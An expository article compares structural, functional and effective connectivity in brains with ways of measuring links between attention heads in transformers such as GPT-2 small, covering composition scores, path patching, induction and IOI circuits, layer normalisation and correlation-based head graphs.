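# Structural and functional connectivity between transformer components: what weights, activations and path patching each show

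## What connectivity means in brains and in transformers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one word to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these networks, often explain a behaviour by naming the heads responsible and the connections between them. "Connection" has more than one meaning in that work, and good evidence for a connection in one sense can be poor evidence for it in another.

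GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A label such as 8.10 gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero. On the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and on sentences of this kind it nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the other name. Head 8.10 writes its output into a part of the model's internal state that head 9.9, one layer later, reads from. This overlap is a property of the weights, so it is there for every sentence, including any on which 8.10 has nothing useful to pass on. The overlap alone therefore can't show whether 8.10's output changes what 9.9 does on this sentence. One could also record both heads over many sentences and see whether their activity varies together, or alter 8.10's output and see whether 9.9 changes. Neuroscientists have long had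 the same choice of evidence, and they have separate names for what each kind establishes.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Structural connectivity is the synapses and fibre tracts that physically link one part of a nervous system to another. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus*, a review of research with scalp electrodes, gives the direct projections between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex as an example. Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship between the signals of different regions, which has no direction and may be indirect. The review's example is the hippocampus and the parahippocampal gyrus, whose signals become more strongly coupled while a person recalls something.

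The neuroscientist Karl Friston discusses the difference between functional and effective connectivity at length in a review in *Brain Connectivity*. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, whatever its cause. Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one system on another. In brain imaging, researchers usually estimate it by fitting an explicit model of the causal influences to their recordings, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

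In a small enough animal, researchers can stimulate neurons directly instead of relying on a model. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to switch on neurons in the head of a nematode worm one at a time while recording calcium signals (a marker of neural activity) from the rest. When they stimulated AVE, a neuron involved in backward movement, the neuron AVA responded. AVE also has synapses onto AVA, and the activity of the two correlates, so this pair happens to be connected in all three senses.

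*C. elegans* has the most mature wiring diagram of any animal, so Randi and colleagues could compare the wiring with how neurons responded to each other. Neurons with a direct synaptic link were more likely to respond to each other than neurons without one, and the odds fell as the number of steps through the wiring diagram grew. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs counted as non-connected under the team's statistical test, and some neurons responded strongly where the diagram predicted almost no response. Of 23,433 pairs measured across 113 animals, 1,310 (6%) passed the test for a reliable response. The test was strict and left many pairs undecided, so 6% is not an estimate of how many pairs can influence each other at all.

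Anatomy constrains activity, because a signal needs a route, but doesn't determine it, because a route can carry a strong signal, a weak one or none. Wiring diagrams often don't even show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The worm neuron AFD, for instance, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but its net effect on AIY is excitatory. Some signals also bypass the wiring and diffuse through the fluid between cells. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* says that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough.

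### How one attention head can reach another

A transformer's heads communicate through a shared running total instead of axons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes a result and adds it back to the vector. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

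Besides its heads, each layer has a block of ordinary neurons (an MLP) that works on every position separately. Moving information between positions is the job of the heads. Write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j. A head multiplies xⱼ by its value matrix V, which compresses the 768 numbers to 64. It takes a weighted average of these short vectors over the current and earlier positions, then expands the average back to 768 numbers with its output matrix O. What it adds to the stream at position i is therefore

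Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ, the attention that position i pays to position j, sums to one over j. The product of O and V is the OV matrix, and it sets what the head copies. Where the head copies from depends on two other matrices. A query matrix Q acts on the stream at position i and a key matrix K acts on the stream at position j, which gives the pair of positions the score

xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

and a softmax function turns these scores into the weights Aᵢⱼ. The product QᵀK is the QK matrix. (The formulas leave out biases, a scaling constant and layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it.) Both products are 768 by 768, but each passes through a 64-number bottleneck, so a head writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and reads through similarly narrow windows.

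Because the stream is a sum, one can separate an earlier head's contribution from everything else a later head reads. That contribution can enter the later head through its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. A standard example of K-composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This requires the key at each position to carry the identity of the token before it, which an earlier "previous-token" head supplies. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 is a previous-token head and head 5.5 is an induction head.

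V-composition changes what the later head moves. If head 1 feeds the values of head 2, the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product A²A¹ (the superscripts number the heads) and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

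The distance between layers matters little, because a vector that a head adds to the stream stays there until a later component subtracts it. By default, the output of a head in layer 0 is still present in layer 11, though Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons subtract earlier outputs. Multiplying an earlier component's write weights by a later one's read weights gives a virtual weight, which acts as a direct connection between the two across any number of layers.

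Every head can in principle reach every head in every later layer. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 pairs of heads in total. An edge is a connection from one component's output to one particular input of a later component, and each receiving head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 possible edges between heads. The architecture provides all of them before any training. Heads in the same layer cannot reach each other because they run in parallel. Head 8.10 coming before head 9.9 is therefore no evidence of a link between them, since the other eleven heads in layer 8 also come before 9.9. Heads also work in small enough subspaces that two of them can share the stream and barely interact, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

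### Indirect object identification

The sentence about John and Mary comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has become the field's usual test case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Every prompt mentions two names, repeats one of them as the subject of the second clause, and stops just before the other name should appear. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

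Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, meaning a set of components and edges that they claim carries it out. It has 26 heads, and the core of it works like this:

- Duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) are active at the last token. They attend to the second "John", pick up the duplication signal, and write it into the stream at the end of the sentence.
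- Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are also active at the last token. They attend to a name earlier in the text and copy it to the output. The S-inhibition signal enters their queries and steers their attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary".

Duplicate-token heads connect to S-inhibition heads through V-composition, and S-inhibition heads connect to name movers through Q-composition. The circuit has four other classes of heads. Previous-token heads feed induction heads, which detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers do little until the regular name movers are disabled.

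Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from head 8.10 into the name movers' queries with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, a procedure they call path patching. The model's preference for the correct name fell significantly, so the provisional answer is that 8.10 affects the name movers, including 9.9, on this task.

The neighbouring head 8.3 shows why the experiment was necessary. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) searched the weights of GPT-2 small for heads that write to the subspace that 9.9 reads from. They found strong connections from part of 8.10, as expected, and from part of 8.3, which is not in the IOI circuit. Head 9.9 normally attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John", by about 0.7, and deleting that part of 8.3 reduced this difference by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 may well matter to 9.9 on other text (Merullo and colleagues suspect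 that it flags plausible continuations), but on IOI sentences its strong connection in the weights has almost no effect.

### Carrying the terms over

The brain terms apply fairly well to transformers. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous conference submission, pairs structural connectivity with weights, functional connectivity with correlations between activations, and effective connectivity with patching. It proposes borrowing tools from network neuroscience but reports no transformer experiments.

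| Kind of connectivity | Evidence between two heads | Needs prompts? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The earlier head's OV matrix lines up with the later head's QK or OV matrix | No | Whether the overlap matters on a given prompt |
| Functional | The activity of the two heads varies together over a set of prompts | Yes | Whether either head affects the other |
| Effective | Changing what the earlier head sends changes the later head or the model's answer | Yes, and usually a second prompt to supply the replacement | Whether the same holds on another task |

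Many writers don't distinguish between the last two rows and call anything measured at run time "functional", including the results of interventions. Randi and colleagues, for example, report "functional connections" throughout and explain in passing that they mean effective ones. This causes little confusion in their paper because the stimulation is obvious. Using one term for both is riskier for transformers, because the activity of two heads can rise and fall together only because both read from the same earlier head. In what follows, "functional" means statistical dependence and "effective" means causal influence.

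Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) show why the last cell of the table matters. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, they gave five models identical facts about which arrows exist between three points A, B and C, and changed only the instruction. One version asked whether a path runs from A through B to C, and the other asked whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. They then nudged the output of a chosen head and measured the response later in the network. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of the five, the influence of one head on a second went from −0.0145 under the path instruction to 0.00101 under the direct-arrow instruction, while its influence on a third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The weights were the same throughout. These measurements cover only a few selected heads and one later point in the stream per model, so they don't show how common such shifts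 are across a whole network, but they do show that an effective connection is not a fixed property of a pair of heads. Like the worm atlas, they also include influence that passes through intermediate components, whereas path patching can isolate the direct route.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of the differences make transformers easier to study. *A Path Already Walked* notes that transformers are fully observable and brains only partly so. An experimenter can inspect every weight and activation in a transformer, replace the signal on any single edge with an exact value while leaving the others alone, and rerun the same prompt under the same conditions. By contrast, Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to cover 66% of the neuron pairs in the head, and a given pair's response could vary between trials in size and even in sign.

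Transformers also largely avoid the difficulty of feedback. Coupling in the brain is mostly reciprocal, and Friston and colleagues note that the resulting loops rule out one standard family of causal models. While a transformer computes its next token, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Transformers also have no counterpart to the chemicals that diffuse beyond the worm's synapses. One head affects another only through the stream and through weights that anyone with the model can read. If the weights suggest a connection but the intervention finds none, a missing pathway can't explain the mismatch, though it sometimes does in the worm.

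The transformer is harder to study in one respect, though, because its wiring is a matter of degree. An anatomist can check whether two neurons share a synapse and count the synapses, but two heads in different layers always share the residual stream, and their virtual weight will almost never be exactly zero. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. With so many components sharing so few dimensions, we should expect any two to overlap somewhat, whether or not the overlap does anything for the model. A structural claim about heads 8.10 and 9.9 therefore has to include both the size of their overlap and the size expected between unrelated heads.

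## The composition score: measuring a connection from weights alone

Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring the overlap between two heads with a number that later work calls the composition score. The score compares the size of the product of the two heads' matrices with the sizes of the separate matrices. It lies between 0 and 1 and requires only the weights. Q-, K- and V-composition each have their own version.

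### The three formulas

Call the earlier head 1 and the later head 2. OV₁ is then the earlier head's OV matrix, and QK₂ and OV₂ are the two matrices of the later head. The scores are:

- Q-composition: ‖QK₂ᵀ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- K-composition: ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)
- V-composition: ‖OV₂ OV₁‖ / (‖OV₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One can read it as a measure of amplification, because it is proportional to the typical length of the matrix's output when the inputs are random and have no preferred direction.

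In each numerator, OV₁ acts first, turning what head 1 attends to into the vector it writes. The matrix to the left of OV₁ is the part of head 2 that receives this vector. The denominator removes the effect of the matrices' overall size, so doubling every entry of OV₁ leaves the score unchanged.

The transpose in the first formula distinguishes the query side from the key side. When position i attends to position j, head 2 computes the attention score xᵢᵀ QK₂ xⱼ. Suppose head 1 has added a vector o to the stream. If it added o at position j, the key side, the attention score gains the term xᵢᵀ QK₂ o, in which QK₂ acts on o. If it added o at position i, the query side, the new term is oᵀ QK₂ xⱼ. This equals (QK₂ᵀ o)ᵀ xⱼ, so the transpose acts on o. If earlier heads have written at both positions, a further term combines the two outputs, and neither composition score covers it. For V-composition,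 the later head applies OV₂ to whatever it attends to.

The full K-composition product is Q₂ᵀ K₂ O₁ V₁. Only the middle part, K₂ O₁, relates what head 1 writes to what head 2's keys read. Head 2's query weights and head 1's value weights still affect the score, because they help determine which shared directions count most.

### What counts as a high score

The score is easiest to interpret when each head handles a single direction. Suppose head 1 writes only along a unit vector u, with gain g, and head 2 reads only along a unit vector v, with gain h, so that both matrices have rank one. The norm of the product is then g · h · |v·u|, and the denominator is g · h. The score is therefore |v·u|, the absolute cosine of the angle between the write and read directions, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

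A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 such directions. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate channels, each with one read direction, one write direction and a gain called the singular value. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use it to rewrite the score as

score² = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ (vᵢ·uⱼ)²

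Here uⱼ is a write direction of head 1, and qⱼ is that direction's share of the head's total squared gain. vᵢ is a read direction of head 2, and pᵢ is its share of head 2's total squared gain. Each head's shares add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions.

This form gives the expected score of two unrelated heads. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1/d by symmetry. The squared cosine between two random directions therefore also averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of such squared cosines. The score is the square root of such an average, so it is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has width 768.

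Random scores also vary very little. A formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces implies a standard deviation of about 0.0004 for heads with 64 equal gains. But trained weights are not random draws, and even the most random-looking comparisons in GPT-2 small have a noticeably different spread from the one the formula predicts. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution with significance tests based on the formula, which would make a score of 0.04 look overwhelmingly significant.

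Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes, so a score of zero means that two heads compose as much as random matrices would on average. Without this step, almost every pair of heads would appear to have some connection. They remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, so most pairs score below zero. This fits their observation that heads can use separate parts of the residual stream without interacting. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change which pairs rank highest, since heads of the same shape all share the same baseline.

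Two heads can also score far below 1, the top of the scale, even when their subspaces overlap completely. If one head writes to 64 directions and the other reads from the same 64, all with equal gains, each read direction matches one write direction and is perpendicular to the other 63. The squared score is then 1/64, so the score is 0.125. Only heads that put most of their gain into a few directions can score much higher.

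One remedy is to pair the two heads' gains in order of size, largest with largest, multiply the gains within each pair, and use the square root of the sum of the squared products as the new denominator. No rotation of the two heads can make the numerator larger than this, so a score of 1 now means that the heads match as well as their gains allow. The score of the matched heads above rises from 0.125 to 1.

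Counting dimensions instead of measuring gains would not distinguish pairs of heads that interact strongly from pairs that barely interact. The score would be the fraction of the dimensions head 1 writes to that survives head 2's reading matrix. In a 768-dimensional stream, a reading matrix of rank 64 erases a 704-dimensional subspace, but a typical 64-dimensional write subspace has no direction in common with it. All 64 dimensions survive, so almost every pair would score 1.

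### Strong and weak channels in one head

Because the composition score weights each direction by its gain, it can be low for a real connection. Suppose a head writes along direction e₁ with gain 10 and along a perpendicular direction e₂ with gain 1. The norm of its OV matrix is √(10² + 1²) = √101. A later head that reads only e₁ scores 10/√101 = 0.995. A later head that reads only e₂ scores 1/√101 = 0.0995, even though it reads exactly a direction that the first head writes along.

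The second score is still above the random baseline of 0.036. At a gain ratio of 28 to 1 it would fall just below, and a perfectly aligned reader would score as less connected than chance. The tighter denominator hardly helps, since the two readers then score 1 and 0.1.

A low gain isn't evidence that the channel is unimportant, because the later head may amplify it. Multiplying the second reader's weights by 100 makes the signal it passes on 100 times larger but leaves its score at 0.0995.

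This concentration is common among the strongest links in GPT-2 small. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined the five highest-scoring pairs for each type of composition. In many of these pairs, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms made up most of the squared score. A high score therefore often reflects a few dominant directions.

### The induction circuit in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues used the score on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Without MLPs, a first-layer head can influence a second-layer head only through Q-, K- or V-composition. Most pairs of heads showed negligible composition. The exception was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were induction heads.

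Suppose the text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some way further on, "Mrs" again. The circuit predicts "Dursley" as follows:

1. At the position of the first "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one step back to "Mrs". It writes a vector that encodes "Mrs" into the stream at the position of "Dursley".
2. In the next layer, the induction head computes a key for every position. The key at "Dursley" now contains information about "Mrs", the token before it.
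3. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query from the current token. This query matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

If the text contains no earlier match, the induction head attends to a special token at the start and does nothing.

The K-composition score measures a matrix that appears directly in this mechanism. If the first-layer head attends fully to the previous token, it contributes this term to the induction head's attention score:

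xᵢᵀ QK₂ OV₁ xⱼ₋₁

where xᵢ represents the current token and xⱼ₋₁ the token just before the candidate position. The circuit works if the term is large when these two tokens are the same. A high K-composition score shows that the product QK₂ OV₁ is large relative to its factors, but it doesn't show that the product matches identical tokens.

The models in this study add positional information only when computing queries and keys, and don't store it in the residual stream. Models that do store it there, such as GPT-2 small, can also form induction heads in a second way.

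### Checks and a correction

Elhage and colleagues looked at the product's eigenvalues to test whether it matches identical tokens. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When a matrix relates tokens to tokens, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens increases the score of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but one that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive ones.

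All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both places where the explanation requires them, the K-composition term and the OV circuit. This is separate evidence from the high K-composition scores that led to these heads being studied. The score ignores sign, so a high value gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, and K-composition doesn't force the OV matrix to copy. However, positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, and a matrix can have only positive ones while still lowering the logits of some of the tokens it receives.

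A second check tested the induction heads' behaviour on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier occurrence of the current token and attended to the token after it. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on random text, so this is good evidence for the matching rule.

The third check concerned V-composition. No single pair of heads had a high V-composition score, but many weak pairs might still matter together. Paths through two heads can't be switched off directly because they are not separate components, so the check isolates their contribution over several runs. The first run is normal and saves every attention pattern. The second reuses these patterns and saves the head outputs without adding them to the stream, so only the direct path from input token to prediction remains. The third adds the saved outputs to the stream, which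 restores the paths through exactly one head. Each additional run allows paths one head longer, and the change in the model's prediction error shows what those paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little. Because the attention patterns stay fixed throughout, this result is not evidence against Q- or K-composition.

The figure that presented the scores later needed a correction. Reversing a matrix product from AB to BA preserves its trace and nonzero eigenvalues, and the software also reversed products when computing the Frobenius norm. But reversal can change that norm (AB can be zero when BA isn't). The software instead computed how much an induction head builds its query from the subspace that the previous-token head moves information into. Induction circuits have this feature, so the figure made them stand out and filtered out other kinds of composition.

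In the corrected figure, the link from the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition overall. Two of the induction heads also compose with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main finding still holds, but the bug made the original result look neater than it was.

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement on a publicly available two-layer attention-only model. They took the two heads that behaved most like previous-token heads and compared each with the strongest induction head. One pair had a high K-composition score and the other a low one, but many other pairs in the model also had fairly high scores. A researcher can use the score to find an induction circuit, but one who didn't already know what to look for would have had to rule out several other pairs.

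### What the score leaves out

Reversing the sign of OV₁ reverses everything that head 1 writes and leaves all three scores unchanged. In the induction circuit, this would make the induction head avoid the position it should attend to. The score also does not show what information a shared direction carries, which could be a token's identity, its position or something with no obvious name.

The composition score also leaves out attention patterns. Two heads may have a high V-composition score, but if head 2 attends only to the first token, it can read only what head 1 wrote there. At that position, head 1 can attend only to the first token itself, so the pair moves no information from any other token.

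The score also treats all inputs as equally likely, but Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations favour some directions over others. In the earlier example of a head that writes with gains of 10 and 1, if the weak channel receives inputs 20 times larger than the strong channel does on ordinary text, it writes twice as much as the strong one, but its reader still scores 0.0995. A high-gain channel can also dominate the score even if ordinary text almost never uses it.

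A full transformer also has routes that the score doesn't measure. An MLP can read what head 1 wrote, transform it and write the result where head 2 will read it. Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. The two-layer model has no MLPs, so it is a more favorable case for the score than GPT-2 small.

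### Layer normalisation and the scale of the weights

Before a head reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. The standard deviation depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can reproduce the division. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable factor on every path through that layer, and acknowledge that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

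Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show that the division also lets separate signals interfere. Suppose head 2 reads a signal of length 3 but not a perpendicular signal of length 4. Their sum has length 5, so after the division the head receives 3/5 = 0.6. If the perpendicular signal doubles to 8, the head receives only 3/√73, or about 0.35, although the signal it reads was the same before the division. The composition score between head 2 and the source of the perpendicular signal can be zero in both cases.

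It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Menary and colleagues trained models to do addition, then changed the lengths of the vectors inside the attention heads by up to about 10%. In roughly 1% of cases, a head switched its attention from one token to another. They expect a fully trained model to handle the interference on familiar inputs, and consider unfamiliar inputs the greater risk.

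The learned gains cause a more immediate difficulty. Folding them into the matrix that reads the stream, instead of leaving them in the normalisation step, changes the score but not the model's output. Suppose a later head reads two coordinates of the stream, e₁ and e₂, each with gain 1. Its score with the writer from before is 0.71. If the learned gains are 1 for e₁ and 10 for e₂, folding them in changes the reader's gains to 1 and 10, and the score drops to 0.14. The folded version better describes what the head reads, since the gains act on every signal that reaches it.

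Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the effect in GPT-2 small. They folded the gains into the reading weights and removed the mean from the writing weights. Removing the mean also leaves the output unchanged, because layer normalisation subtracts it anyway. They compared the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each type of composition before and after these changes. Only 1 of the 20 Q-composition pairs stayed on the list, compared with 4 for K-composition and 11 for V-composition, or 16 of 60 in total.

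Dividing by the norms doesn't fully remove differences in scale between layers. In GPT-2 small, the norms of QK matrices fall with depth and those of OV matrices rise. V-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.39. A head's norm can grow because the head writes more strongly in directions that a particular later head doesn't read. This lowers the score even if the signal between the two heads stays the same.

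Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to know which form of the weights each study used. TransformerLens, a library many interpretability researchers use, applied the folding and centring by default when it loaded a model until version 4.0.0, released in September 2026. That default has changed, so code that computes composition scores for GPT-2 small may now produce a very different list of top connections.

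## What recorded activations show: correlation and direct contribution

The composition score treats every direction in the residual stream as equally likely to carry a signal, but on real text some directions carry far more than others. Researchers can avoid this assumption by recording the heads' activations on actual prompts. They can then correlate the activations of different heads over many prompts, which measures functional connectivity, or multiply the recorded vectors by the weights, which gives the amount an earlier head adds to a later head's input on one prompt. Both methods leave the model unchanged, so neither directly shows what would happen if the connection were missing.

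### Building a graph of heads

Researchers who map brain activity usually record one number per region at each moment and correlate the resulting series. A head produces a vector instead of a number, so comparing heads takes more steps. A common method is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), and building a graph with it goes like this:

1. Run the model on N prompts and record a vector from each head on each prompt, for example its output at the last token. Each head now has a table with N rows.
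2. Centre each table and use the singular value decomposition to keep only the directions that account for most of the variation, often 99%.
3. For two heads, find a weighted sum of one head's kept coordinates and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the prompts. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the sums before it, give ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on.
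4. Combine the canonical correlations into one edge weight. Standard SVCCA takes their mean.
5. Keep the edges with the highest weights and drop the rest.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, applied a version of this to six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning with hidden rules. They recorded each head's query vectors, not its outputs, and averaged them over the model's answer tokens. They kept the top 25% of all head pairs as edges.

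An edge in this graph shows that two heads' queries, which help determine where each head attends, change together. It does not reflect what the heads write to the residual stream. Averaging over the answer's tokens also makes it harder to detect any link that operates at only one or two of them.

Stretching or shrinking one of a head's kept directions doesn't change the canonical correlations, so a direction with 2% of the head's variation counts as much as one with 50%. Canonical correlations also have no sign. If each head has only one kept direction, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so two heads that always move in opposite directions score the same as two that always move together.

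Huang and colleagues summed atanh(ρ) over the canonical correlations instead of taking their mean. They wanted to emphasise strong correlations, and atanh(ρ) grows steeply as ρ approaches 1. However, they acknowledge that the sum also grows with the number of directions. Ten canonical correlations of 0.9 give a weight of 14.7, while sixty of 0.4 give 25.4, despite their lower mean.

Canonical correlations can also be high by chance, because the analysis searches many directions in both sets of activations for the most correlated pair. If it keeps 64 directions for each of two unrelated heads, their largest canonical correlation over 400 prompts will still be about 0.7. As with the composition score, the raw number means little unless it is compared with the value expected for unrelated heads.

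Keeping a fixed share of the pairs of heads gives every model a graph of the same density. This makes the graphs' shapes comparable, but it guarantees plenty of edges even in a model whose heads barely correlate. Heads in the same layer can also be connected, although they can't influence each other.

Treating attention heads as the nodes of the graph is a choice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention weights into specialised components and finds that these usually span several heads, so a single computation may appear in the graph as a cluster of correlated heads.

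### Whole networks and single edges

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether their graphs have small-world structure, which neuroscientists have linked to higher intelligence in people. In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to connect to each other (high clustering), and short paths join most pairs of nodes (high efficiency). The small-world index is

(C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

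where C is the clustering, E is the efficiency, and "rand" marks the average over shuffled graphs in which every node keeps its number of edges. A typical shuffled graph scores about 1.

Models that predicted the reference answers better always had a higher index. On questions about attributes, the index ranged from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B. It also rose during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Over seven checkpoints, its index on spatial questions went from 0.46 to 1.19, while the average prediction error per answer token fell from 0.83 to 0.37.

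Differences in model size and amount of training could explain both trends. Ranking the six models by index also ranks them by size (two tie at 8 billion parameters), and later checkpoints have seen more text, so anything that changes with size or training would track reasoning in the same way. Neighbouring models are also hard to tell apart by index, with Qwen3-14B at 1.82 ± 0.27 and Qwen3-8B at 1.59 ± 0.28 over three seeds. Llama-3.2-1B and all but the last Pythia checkpoint score below 1, which means they are less small-world than shuffled graphs by this index.

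The study's only intervention was pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Huang and colleagues divided each graph into communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of the head's edge weight that stays inside its own community, and the bridge score measures how evenly the weight spreads over all communities. They measured a head's importance by how sensitive the prediction error is to the size of its output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had low bridge scores, compared with 37% of the rest. So the team pruned less from heads and layers with high core and low bridge scores.

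Huang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights in Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a standard pruning method. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 71.1 with uniform pruning and 52.6 when they used their graph's scores to decide where to prune more. When they used the scores to choose only between heads, not layers, perplexity rose to about 98, worse than with uniform pruning. The graph seems to contain useful information about which layers to prune less. These results give much less reason to trust it about individual heads, and the researchers didn't test any individual edge.

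Mohapatra and Bassett, whose arrow-reading task appeared earlier, were also inspired by functional brain networks, but they intervened instead of correlating. In each of five models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1), they measured influence between the six pairs formed by three heads and one later point in the residual stream.

In Gemma and Qwen, they also edited an early activation to make the model answer about one fact while the prompt asked about another. The edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. The pattern of influence over the six pairs moved most of the way to the pattern for a prompt that asks about the fact the model now answered about, with the squared distance falling by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. A linear map from one head's change to a later head's response predicted new responses better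 if it came from the same internal state as those responses. Its error was 54% lower in Gemma, but only 5% lower in Qwen, than the error of an average of the maps from the edited and unedited states.

These results are good evidence that the influence between particular heads depends on the model's internal state as well as its weights. However, they cover six pairs of heads per model, and Gemma has 672 heads and Qwen 1,600. In one measurement that included every head, the typical head in the later layers responded mainly to the new fact after the edit, so the change reached most of the later network. This doesn't show which head passed the information to which. A strong response also doesn't imply a large effect on the answer, since undoing the edit at either of two later heads reversed less than 2% of the shift in the answer.

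### Correlation without a connection

Suppose an earlier head writes a signal s to the stream, and two later heads, A and B, both read it. Each also responds to something of its own. A comes before B but writes in a direction that neither B nor anything else reads. Over four prompts, their outputs are:

| Prompt | Signal s | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
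| 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The correlation between A and B is 16/20 = 0.8, but deleting A's output would leave all four of B's values unchanged. The whole correlation comes from s. Subtracting s leaves 1, −1, 1, −1 for A and 1, −1, −1, 1 for B, which have zero correlation.

In a real model, this correction would have to account for everything that both heads read, including the token embeddings, the MLPs and all the earlier heads. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the IOI circuit both receive the S-inhibition signal in their queries, so their activity probably correlates, but neither can affect the other because they are in the same layer.

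### Connection without correlation

Correlation can also miss a strong connection when a head's output is nearly the same on every prompt. Suppose A's output is 5.1, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.9 on four prompts. B's output is twice A's plus 2, 2, −2 and −2 from other sources, or 12.2, 11.8, 8.2 and 7.8. The correlation is 0.10, but deleting A would lower B's average from 10 to 0. If A's output were exactly constant, the correlation would be undefined.

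The correlation between two heads' activations depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so any part of the duplication signal that only marks the presence of a repeat will be nearly constant. Adding prompts with three different names would make that part vary, and the correlation between the heads that send and receive it could rise sharply without any change in the model.

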